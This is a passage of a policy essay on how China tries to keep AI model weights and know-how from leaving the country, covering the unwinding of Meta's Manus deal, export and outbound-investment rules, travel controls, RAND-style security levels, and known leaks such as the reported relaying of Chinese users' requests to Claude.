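Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus by mid-June, according to Lee (2026) in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. It gave certain users until 23 August to back up their work before it deleted data they had generated since the day of the acquisition, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

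The shares went to Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), which had all backed Manus before Meta did. They paid roughly what Meta had paid, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). Tencent was to become the largest shareholder without gaining control. A source quoted by 杨 said regulators had directed the transfer. In October, Butterfly Effect raised more than US$500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

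Beijing ended Meta's ownership of Manus and its access to Manus's running systems within about four months of the order, largely by pressuring people and companies with ties to China. The founders had come to Beijing when the NDRC called them, and Tencent could hardly ignore a regulator's wishes. Beijing would have had much less leverage if the founders had stayed in Singapore and the earlier investors had all been American.

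It's much less clear that the state recovered any know-how. Meta had owned Manus for almost four months when the order came, and for more than five when it cut the links. It had described the two teams as "deeply integrated". Meta's engineers could have studied Manus's code and learned which designs worked, and they would keep that knowledge after the shares were sold. Chinese officials also have no obvious way to check whether copies of the code remain on Meta's servers in the United States. This limit is serious here because much of Manus's value reportedly lay in how it coordinated several AI models, a kind of design that an engineer can learn and rebuild elsewhere.

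The order did not bring the company back to China either. In August, the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators had told Manus that they would not interfere in its operations once it separated from Meta, according to now財經's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. The travel ban looks more like a way to make the founders cooperate in undoing the sale than a way to keep their knowledge in China. Officials would have had little reason to plan its end at that point if they had meant it to keep that knowledge in the country.

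*Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, June 2026) reported that Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China. This might make a Hong Kong listing possible, but a person familiar with the matter said the process would not start before 2027.

The buyers may have done well. Manus's annual recurring revenue had reached US$400–500 million by June, so they got a much larger business for about the same price. However, some of the growth came from Meta's advertising system and may not last without it.

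### Export licences and the catalogue

The inbound review was only one of three sets of rules that bore on a case like Manus's.

| Rules | In force since | What they cover | Main power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology export regulations and catalogue | 2002 | Listed technology that leaves China | Refusing a licence |
| Foreign investment security review | 2021 | Foreign investment in China, direct or indirect | Blocking or undoing a deal |
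| Outbound investment regulation | 1 July 2026 | Investment abroad from China, with the technology and staff that go with it | Ordering a halt or a sale, fines, bans on new investment |

MOFCOM and the science ministry publish the catalogue, which has two lists. Companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list, and they need a licence from the commerce authorities to export those on the restricted list. They can export other technologies after registering the contract.

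The ministries can change the lists quickly. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, they added technology for personalized recommendations to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable. The same revision added several technologies for voice interaction, along with "interactive understanding", a phrase officials could probably stretch to cover a chatbot. A company building an AI agent can't easily tell from such an entry whether it needs a licence.

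Kenneth Zhou thinks Manus's algorithms and system design may have needed approval under these rules, but he doesn't identify a catalogue entry that covers them. Under the investment review, officials could undo the sale without having to show that Manus had exported a listed technology.

Export control may still matter for other companies. In 2026 the authorities opened investigations into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws, three people told Reuters in the story carried by The Straits Times. The story doesn't name the other start-ups or report any result from the investigations. From September 2026, a breach of these laws can also lead to an exit ban.

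### The outbound investment rules

The State Council approved the new outbound investment regulation on 17 April 2026, ten days before the Manus order, according to Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). The order therefore can't have prompted the regulation, though officials were reviewing Manus while they finished it. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) presents the regulation's 34 articles as promoting openness and protecting investors as well as safeguarding national security.

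Article 13 deals with technology that leaves China in the course of an investment. It forbids exporting prohibited technology, or restricted technology without permission. According to the lawyers Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), the ban extends to indirect routes:

- sending technicians abroad
- organizing staff to work in another country
- giving technical guidance across the border
- arranging training abroad

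According to Xie and colleagues, Article 13 covers controlled technology, so sending an engineer to Singapore is a breach only if what she takes or teaches there is on one of the lists. Free Malaysia Today describes this rule as a ban on moving talent abroad in sensitive sectors without approval, which is probably too broad. The difference may be small in practice, because a cautious company that can't tell whether its methods are on a list will ask before sending anyone.

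Suppose a lab in Hangzhou wants to open an office in Singapore to adapt its model for foreign banks. Xie and colleagues advise such a company to check whether the foreign team could access its model parameters or its research systems in China. The company should also ask whether running the model on foreign computers counts as exporting a technical service, and whether customizing it for a bank requires a licence. The lab would have to keep asking these questions after the office opened, because a later funding round or new data-sharing arrangement could raise them again.

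Under Article 15, investments that may affect national security also need a security review. Xie and colleagues noted that supporting rules still had to define what the review covers. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) describes the regulation as the end of "offshore washing", its term for putting a foreign corporate structure around a Chinese technology company. By the firm's reading, even a deal entirely between foreign companies may now face review if it could affect China's security. After the Manus order, Chinese state television said the target was the irregular practice of going abroad "by taking a bath", or washing off a company's Chinese identity. Beijing therefore apparently doesn't object to every foreign expansion.

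Officials can confiscate violators' illegal gains and fine them up to 10% of the amount invested. They can fine the managers responsible up to 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000), which is unlikely to deter the founders of a company worth billions. They can also order a company to sell its foreign assets and can ban it from investing abroad for one to three years. Both are much stronger deterrents to a lab that wants foreign customers.

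If the regulation had existed in mid-2025, officials could have stepped in when Manus's engineers and code left for Singapore, rather than after Meta had bought the company. This is the rule's main security advantage, because refusing a licence before a move keeps the technology in the country, whereas by the time officials order a purchase unwound, the buyer has had time to learn from the technology. But officials have to notice the move first. A start-up of a few dozen people can relocate one engineer at a time, and in mid-2025 Manus had been well known for only a few months.

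### Who may fund a lab

The earliest reported control on funding is the Zhejiang government's screening of DeepSeek's would-be investors before they could meet the company's leaders. This makes some sense as a security measure. Serious investors ask to see a company's finances, plans and technical results before investing, so a hostile one could learn a lot and then back out. The inbound security review wouldn't catch this because it covers only actual investments.

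Two reports suggest that officials want to extend control over funding to other labs. In April 2026 the NDRC said it would look much more closely at foreign investment in Chinese AI companies, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Officials at the MOFCOM-led meetings that summer raised the possibility of restricting who can fund domestic AI start-ups, according to a single anonymous source.

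It's hard to tell how much difference Chinese screening makes, since American investment rules also keep US money out. Manus's backers worried about those rules long before Beijing intervened. If DeepSeek's later funding rounds had no American investors, either government could have kept them out. DeepSeek may also not have needed their money, since its founder put in so much himself.

### Talks on limiting foreign access

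In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission also attended. The participants hadn't settled the scope of the limits. Two sources said they might cover open models as well as closed ones, and two said they might apply only to future models. None of the companies or agencies commented.

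One source said officials had also discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national-security offence. China already punishes people who steal trade secrets for foreign organizations, with five years or more in prison in serious cases. The proposal might therefore affect the length of sentences less than what counts as an offence and who investigates it. "Any leak" could include a careless remark, and the state-security police would presumably take over cases that companies now often handle themselves.

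Officials' concern about the American model Mythos helps to explain the timing. Two of the sources said the authorities feared that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. That fear gives China good reason to improve its defences, and perhaps to want an equivalent model, but less reason to stop foreigners from using Chinese models, unless officials expect a future Chinese model to be as dangerous in foreign hands.

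In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts proposed a more detailed system with three tiers, according to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file them with the authorities, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or limited to use inside China.

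The proposal would be difficult to apply. The summary, as Reuters reported it, gives no threshold between the tiers, and a model that counts as frontier in May could be ordinary by December. A domestic-only tier also can't work for downloadable weights, because anyone in China could send a copy abroad within hours. A lab would have to keep such a model on its own servers and give access only to users in China.

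The labs' behavior is the best evidence of what officials decided afterwards. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, it was the strongest open-weight model in the world by Raschka's index, so it would have been an obvious candidate for the top tier. Either officials had not imposed a general ban on releasing such models when it came out, or they did not think this one needed to be withheld.

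### Why labs still publish their weights

Chinese labs have good commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. A foreign bank that distrusts Chinese servers can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending any data to China. Foreign cloud companies can supply computing power, which greatly helps labs that are short of advanced chips. A start-up such as Moonshot also gets users and a reputation among engineers that it couldn't easily buy with advertising. The main drawback is that anyone can sell access to the model without sharing the revenue with the lab.

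The government also supports open release as policy. In its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan, the State Council listed a thriving open-source ecosystem among the foundations the state should strengthen. A month earlier, China had called for international open-source communities in its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Openness helps Beijing present itself as a supplier of AI to countries that can't build their own. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 strengthened China's case, because nobody can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. China would weaken that case if it cut off foreign users of future models.

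The law leaves room for this policy. The technology export regulations define an export as a transfer through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Posting weights on a public website for free doesn't clearly fit any of these. This ambiguity might explain why the legal experts proposed a separate system for open-source AI instead of applying the catalogue.

In September 2025, DeepSeek explained in *Nature* how it had trained R1, about six months after the first reports that its parent company was holding employees' passports. A state might reasonably encourage publication and still try to stop researchers from leaving. A lab chooses what to publish and when, usually after it has started work on something better, while a departing researcher takes everything she knows, including the plans for the next model. However, publishing a model's weights leaves the state less to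 protect.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The stated aim was to limit misuse, which is a different concern from keeping technology in China.

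Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Commercial reasons are enough to explain the decision. Alibaba sells access to its Max models through its cloud business, and it had kept earlier ones closed well before the MOFCOM-led meetings. Alibaba took part in those meetings, while Reuters did not name Moonshot among the participants, but this does not show that official pressure led Alibaba to withhold the weights.

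## Which kinds of loss can these controls prevent?

China's travel and investment controls mainly make it harder for people and companies to take know-how abroad. They do little to stop an outsider from breaking into a lab's computers, an employee from copying files, or a competitor from training a model on a chatbot's answers. The table lists eight ways that model weights, know-how or sensitive data can reach an outsider.

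| Route of loss | Chinese control | How it would work | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote hacking | Data-security law, including the police grades for computer systems | Labs must restrict access, keep logs and fix known weaknesses | A state attacker uses a weakness that nobody else has found, or an employee's stolen password |
| Copying by an insider | Access rules, background checks for some posts, criminal law | Fewer people can reach the files, and logs help to identify a thief | The thief has permission to use the files and can hand them over without leaving China |
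| Recruitment or coercion abroad | Travel approval and reports after trips | Fewer staff meet foreign agents, and officials hear about contacts | A foreign service makes contact online or through a visitor to China |
| Emigration and poaching | Travel approval, exit bans, passports held by employers, the family rule | Staff can't leave to take a job abroad | People leave before officials notice them, or stay abroad after an approved trip |
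| Sale or relocation | Investment reviews and export licences | Officials block a deal or undo it | The buyer learns the methods before officials act, as Meta may have done with Manus |
| Publication | No general ban; export rules might cover some cases | Officials could tell a lab to hold something back | Labs publish for commercial reasons, and state policy encourages them |
| Copying through a public service | No rule aimed at it; officials have discussed limits on foreign access | Foreigners could not query the best models | Foreign users go through an intermediary, or download an open-weight model instead |
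| Moves between Chinese labs | Trade-secret law and employment contracts | The old employer can sue | Staff change jobs legally and take their skills with them |

Travel controls directly affect only two of these routes, recruitment abroad and emigration. They may also help keep companies from relocating, since a start-up can't easily move to Singapore if its engineers have to stay in Hangzhou. Publication is by far the largest known route for the loss of model weights.

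The state and the labs have different interests when staff move between Chinese companies. If an engineer leaves DeepSeek for Alibaba, DeepSeek loses know-how but China doesn't. Travel restrictions could increase such moves, because engineers who can't take jobs abroad may take them at other Chinese companies instead. Each move also means a foreign intelligence service could obtain the same secret from more people and computer systems.

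### What security specialists recommend

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, describes how a developer could protect its weights against attackers of different strengths. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 methods of attack. They sorted attackers into five classes. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and up to US$1,000, and the strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to US$1 billion. Each class has a matching security level, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

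The benchmark tables for the five levels list about 164 measures, most of which are engineering or the day-to-day work of a security team. Thirteen come under personnel security, including training, programmes for detecting disloyal staff, and bodyguards for people who handle sensitive material. None of the measures restricts travel or involves a political party. The vetting of investors, which is listed outside personnel security, resembles what the Zhejiang government reportedly did for DeepSeek.

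Engineering can protect weights in ways that travel approval can't. Under one measure from the third level, a lab lets researchers run whatever code they like on the weights but limits the data leaving the server each year to less than 1% of the weights' size. At that rate, copying the whole file would take more than a century. RAND warns that a thief might need only a tenth of the data or less, since a compressed or partial copy can still be useful, but even a tenth would take more than ten years. The limit works equally well against a hacker, a bribed employee and an honest employee whose laptop a hacker controls, wherever they live.

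No such limit can protect know-how, because a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework to know-how with the help of 20 experts. It lists 44 methods of attack, including six added specifically for know-how. One is the risk from former employees. Another is elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation until the other person gives away something sensitive without noticing. The experts consistently ranked spying through people as the most serious threat.

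Even so, only 17 of the 108 measures in the tables for know-how concern personnel, and only two of those concern travel. At the fourth level, staff need approval before trips abroad, especially to high-risk destinations. At the fifth, an employer might forbid some trips and house staff on site. The main principle is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. In one of the report's examples, a data specialist needs to know how well a secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. She gets a summary of the results but never sees the recipe, so a foreign intelligence service that recruited her would get only the summary.

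These counts are a crude guide, because one measure can matter more than twenty others. Both reports deal with what companies can do for themselves, so the absence of exit bans and investment reviews doesn't imply that those measures don't work. Companies can restrict travel, however, so it is more significant that travel approval appears only at the fourth level, on top of everything in the first three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. A lab that restricts travel before fixing such problems has started with one of the more expensive measures. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek or Alibaba has done this, because neither the labs nor the state has published enough about the labs' internal security.

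Later American work on the fifth level also treats staff as one part of a larger problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for AI data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants that covers computer networks, buildings, insiders and suppliers. IFP, an American think tank, wants a national programme to reach the fifth level and lists personnel security as one of five needs.

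These plans do give governments a role. RAND thought in 2024 that no lab could yet reach the fifth security level, and that reaching it would probably take help from national-security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say much the same about protecting know-how, where the top levels call for government-standard vetting and specially shielded buildings. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim that companies can't provide the necessary security alone. But the government help in these plans is mostly expertise, vetting and secure facilities, and reports from China cover travel permits much more than any of these.

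### Why people matter for know-how

Part of a lab's know-how, which sociologists call tacit knowledge, exists only in its staff. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and that perhaps nobody can. Documents and computer files can't fully convey it. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be written down, copied and sent to a stranger.

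MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that tacit knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons, drawing on the history of the bomb and designers' recollections. They argued that if all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have the old documents but would still have to rediscover much of the skill.

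Physicists on the Manhattan Project underestimated how hard it would be to design the bomb, according to an account in The Independent. They expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

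If AI development depends on unwritten know-how, exit controls protect knowledge that encryption can't. A rival could steal every document in a Chinese lab and still struggle to train a comparable model without the people who wrote them. This fits jhallard's view that no lab has a fixed recipe.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because much more AI knowledge is explicit. Researchers publish papers and code, and outsiders can study open-weight models. Practice is also much easier, since an AI researcher can test many ideas on a small model within days, while a bomb designer needs fissile material and a test site. Outsiders can therefore learn skills they lack much faster in AI.

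Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are easy to describe. Participants in the 2025 workshop for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that the attention mechanism behind today's language models is simple enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call. Requiring approval for travel does little to protect such an idea, since an engineer can reveal it without leaving her desk. An AI coding assistant can also reveal it if the assistant can read more of the company's code than its user can.

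Very large training runs are probably the closest match to weapons design. They cost so much that few people get to practise on one, and labs have little reason to publish what went wrong. Exit controls therefore protect the most know-how when they keep people with this experience in the country, and the least when they apply to a researcher whose best idea is already published.

The value of know-how also depends on who receives it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides know-how, including money, processing plants, specialists in several fields and a test site. Similarly, a stolen training method is of little use to someone without computing power, data and engineers. Leading American labs have all three, so they could immediately use what a Chinese researcher knows, if it is new to them.

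### An invented calculation

How much travel controls reduce total losses depends on how many losses happen through travel. Nobody knows the real figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that without travel controls, Chinese labs would expect ten serious losses over some period, three because staff moved abroad and seven through hacking, insiders and other routes.

| Invented case | Expected losses | Change |
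| --- | --- | --- |
| No travel controls | 10 | – |
| Controls halve the losses through staff moving abroad | 8.5 | −15% |
| A third of the prevented losses then happen by another route | 9 | −10% |
| The controls also cause one new loss | 10 | 0 |

If three of ten losses occur through one route, controls that halve those losses prevent one and a half, or 15% of the total. The reduction is smaller if the adversary switches routes. A foreign intelligence service that can't meet a researcher in Singapore may try to hack her laptop instead, and it will sometimes succeed. If hacking replaces a third of the prevented losses, the net reduction is only one loss. A single new loss caused by the controls would then cancel the benefit.

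Engineering could also prevent one and a half losses, without restricting anyone's travel, by cutting the other seven by a little over a fifth. RAND makes a related point about the whole framework, that extra spending on defenses against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another.

The calculation treats all losses as equally serious, which may understate the value of travel controls. If losing a senior researcher does three times as much harm as any other loss, the ten losses amount to 16 units of harm. Staff moving abroad account for nine of those units, so halving these departures cuts the total by 28%. The case for travel controls is therefore much stronger for a lab whose advantage lies in a few experienced people than for one whose main asset is unreleased weights.

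How well the controls work also depends on why people leave. A foreign intelligence service that wants a particular secret will look for another way to get it if travel is blocked, but an engineer who wanted to move to California for the pay or the climate won't try to get her know-how out by other means. If most know-how leaves China with people like her, little of the loss will shift to other routes, and the controls will keep most of their benefit.

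### New losses the controls could cause

When officials have access to a lab's secrets, those secrets can leak from more places. For its third security level, RAND recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy a model's weights and that no outside service have access to them. An agency that demands a copy of the model breaks these limits, but an inspector who reads only security records doesn't.

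RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief in its analysis, but adds that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. A Chinese lab's own government is therefore one of the parties that could take its model. The state wouldn't consider that a loss unless the copy later leaked.

Travel approval itself creates a smaller risk. To run the system, officials need a list of the people whose knowledge they consider most valuable. A foreign intelligence service would want that list, and the family rule would add the names of those people's relatives to it.

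The risk from resentful staff is harder to quantify. RAND lists disgruntled employees among the attackers that its third security level has to stop, and names revenge as one reason people agree to help an adversary. A researcher who misses her sister's wedding abroad because an official didn't answer her travel request in time has a new grievance and still has access to the lab's files. Very few people in her position would turn to spying, but security also depends on staff being willing to help. RAND cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking sensitive material, which found that in almost 40% of cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Staff who blame the security office for taking their passports may be less likely to report such behaviour.

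More selective controls would probably cause less resentment. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that American labs vet people according to what they can access and the risk that they will pass it on. Its model is an American arms-export rule under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from sensitive work. Employers can instead screen staff for substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel there. Under such a system, a trip can prompt questions but doesn't normally need a permit. China could do something similar by restricting only people who know about a particular unreleased model, and only until its release.

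### What control can still achieve

Defenders of travel controls can fairly object that a table of routes leaves out deterrence. An employee who expects to be caught may never try to copy anything, by any route. RAND also relies on deterrence when it advises labs to tell staff that they monitor access to the weights and will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. It notes that some integrity tests deter misconduct even though they may not identify the culprits. A state can make much more serious threats than an employer can. A Chinese engineer who sells a secret risks prison, and she knows officials could stop her from leaving the country to spend the money abroad.

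Deterrence requires a rule that people understand and a reasonable chance of detection. Severe punishment helps less if engineers can't tell which conversations are illegal or if nobody checks the logs. It also has little effect on foreign hackers, whom Chinese police can't arrest.

Travel controls also give foreign intelligence services fewer chances to approach staff. RAND's experts estimated that a leading intelligence agency using bribery or persuasion against an average technology company with only basic security would have a 60–80% chance of success in a single ordinary operation, and a chance above 80% in a top-priority one. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that keeping agencies away from employees is valuable. Conferences are especially risky because researchers go there to talk about their work, often over dinner with people they have just met.

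A foreign agency can still try to recruit a researcher in China, but the Ministry of State Security watches foreigners there and can arrest the agency's agents. This makes recruitment more expensive and puts the agency's people at risk. RAND assumes that an ordinary operation by a leading agency has about 100 people, a year and up to US$10 million. If recruiting in China uses most of that, the agency has less left for other targets, and some operations will no longer seem worth attempting.

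Even partial protection can be useful because AI secrets lose their value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor whose methods are eight months out of date needs about twice the computing power for the same result. A control that delays a leak by six months could therefore protect much of a secret's value. The benefit is smaller when competitors make the same discovery themselves, which the leading American labs are well placed to do.

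These controls also delay some losses for longer than others. Refusing a conference trip delays a leak only until the researcher next speaks to an outsider. Keeping an experienced engineer in the country for two more years denies a foreign lab two years of her help. China therefore has a stronger security case for preventing senior staff from emigrating than for vetting short trips, although the travel approval that Bloomberg reported covers both.

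## What do known leaks show?

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of an unreleased Chinese model. The known leaks mostly involve user data, police records and internal documents. Where the cause is known, it was usually an unprotected database or a person with legitimate access. In the most recent case, labs themselves sent the data to an American company. Requiring travel approval would probably not have prevented any of these incidents.

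### Users' conversations that reached Claude

The closest thing to a test of the Chinese controls came in September 2026. It involved leading labs, sensitive Chinese data and a regulator that had been checking AI services in the same months. On 10 September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of secretly distilling its model Claude (training their own models on its answers) on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the volume of distillation for five of them.

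| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic reports about users' data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nothing |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded customers' requests as they came in |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded customers' requests as they came in |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Nothing |
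| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Saved customers' sessions and replayed them later |
| SenseTime | No figure | – | Bought records of other people's conversations with Claude |
| MiniMax | No figure | – | Probably collected conversations from a service it ran |

The five figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for roughly four-fifths of them. But most of these exchanges were probably prompts the labs wrote themselves, which put no customer at risk. Stan writes that all seven labs relayed customers' requests, but Anthropic accuses only DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of feeding their own users' conversations to Claude.

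According to Anthropic, Moonshot took some requests from customers who thought they were using Kimi, silently passed them to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least part of the exchanges to train its own models. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. At that rate, it would have relayed about 2.7 million in three months, or an eighth of Moonshot's total, though the ten days may not have been typical.

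Some of the relayed requests contained sensitive material. A Moonshot user who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military uploaded surveillance records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. Another Moonshot user, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, revealed internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies.

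DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force, including a tool that checks people's movements against police records. It also passed on a Chinese technology company's full specifications and strategic aims for a flagship AI programme. In another case, an IT worker's requests exposed login details for a government database linked to the Russian defence ministry.

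In Xiaomi's case the material included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

Anthropic's staff or software evidently examined these conversations closely enough to work out who the users were and what they were doing. If Anthropic's account is right, an American company has already seen Chinese police and military material. The login details were also a danger, because anyone who obtained them could have tried to enter other companies' systems.

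DeepSeek and Moonshot sent this data out themselves to get Claude's answers, and Anthropic says the companies' customers were probably never told. The case is some evidence against the idea that a lab and its government want the same security, since competition with American labs gave the Chinese companies a reason to expose Chinese secrets.

Anthropic competes with all seven labs and has an obvious interest in accusing them. It hasn't published the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check how it identified each lab. Researchers had already complained in July that American distillation claims against Moonshot lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). But the September account is far more detailed than a bare accusation, and the Chinese regulator's reported reaction suggests that Beijing officials took at least the part about user data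 seriously.

### Beijing's public and private responses

China's public statements came shortly before Anthropic's report and answered a different accusation. On 8 September, three American security agencies said in an advisory that Chinese distillation of American models had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

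The Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones that have distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In Xinhua's longer Chinese version, the ministry also accuses American AI companies of imposing unfair terms in their user agreements, such as broad geographical restrictions. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also rejected the accusations, but said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

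None of these statements dealt with Chinese users' data reaching an American company. The CAC, the internet regulator, reportedly took up that issue in private. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter. According to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the CAC sent officials to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices to question executives and staff and judge how serious the leak was. The government feared that military, police and company data had become visible to the Americans, in breach of China's data-security rules.

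The CAC summoned all seven labs but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, even though Alibaba had by far the most exchanges. This fits the view that Beijing objects to losing Chinese data, not to distillation itself, which would make the public defence consistent with the private inquiry.

The inquiry was still open on 22 September, and officials had not decided on a penalty, Stan reported. No later result appears to be public. The CAC did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, or DeepSeek from raising more money, later that autumn. Other Chinese AI companies began checking their own practices, according to Rahmoune (2026), in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*.

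Those voluntary checks and the speed of the summonses are an argument for a central regulator. Within twelve days of an American company's publication, the CAC had summoned seven competitors and frightened others into looking for the same problem, which a trade association could hardly have done.

But the CAC had been investigating AI services, including their data security, since April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* reports that the CAC announced its first results on 6 July and that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were among the companies involved. Moonshot was relaying requests at some point between May and July, and DeepSeek's 14 days were in July. There's no public sign that the CAC noticed either case. It may have been looking mainly at harmful content, or it may have found something and not announced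 it, but the simplest explanation is that Anthropic could see the traffic arriving and the CAC wasn't looking for it.

### Failures at private companies

In January 2025, a few days after R1 made DeepSeek famous, researchers at the security company Wiz found one of its databases open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages and secret keys that DeepSeek's systems used. Anyone who found it could have read it and taken control of it. DeepSeek closed off access soon after Wiz got in touch. Nobody outside the company knows whether someone else had already copied the contents.

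This was a very basic security failure. Exploiting it required no spy, insider or unknown software flaw. An intruder with the secret keys might also have been able to get further into DeepSeek's systems, although Wiz did not try this and found no model weights in the database.

A few days later, the mobile-security company NowSecure reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and protected other data with an outdated method. South Korea's privacy regulator then found that DeepSeek had passed its Korean users' personal data to Chinese and American companies without valid consent. About 1.5 million users may have been affected, according to RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data included what users had typed into the chatbot, which went to the Beijing-based cloud platform Volcano Engine, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says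 DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*.

The Korean case is a privacy violation, not a theft, but it is relevant to the relays of 2026 because more than a year before them, DeepSeek had already sent users' prompts to another company without properly telling the users. Korean officials could order changes for users in Korea, but Chinese customers had to rely on Chinese regulators.

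In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said its commercial models were unharmed and denied rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. The following month it sued a former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million).

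Nothing is known to have left ByteDance, but someone who can alter a training run already has the sort of access a thief needs. The man ByteDance sued was the first author of a paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2024. A state that selects people by strategic value would very likely put a researcher like him on its list, but keeping him from travelling to the conference in Canada would not have protected ByteDance's servers.

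### Failures at state bodies and their contractors

The largest known Chinese leak came from the police. In mid-2022 an anonymous seller offered more than 23 terabytes of records on about a billion people for 10 bitcoin (about US$200,000), saying they came from the Shanghai police. American reporters phoned some of the people in a sample, who confirmed details that only the police should have known. Security researchers traced the leak to a management page for the database that had been open to the internet without a password since about April 2021. The page stayed open for roughly ten months after the Data Security Law took effect in September 2021.

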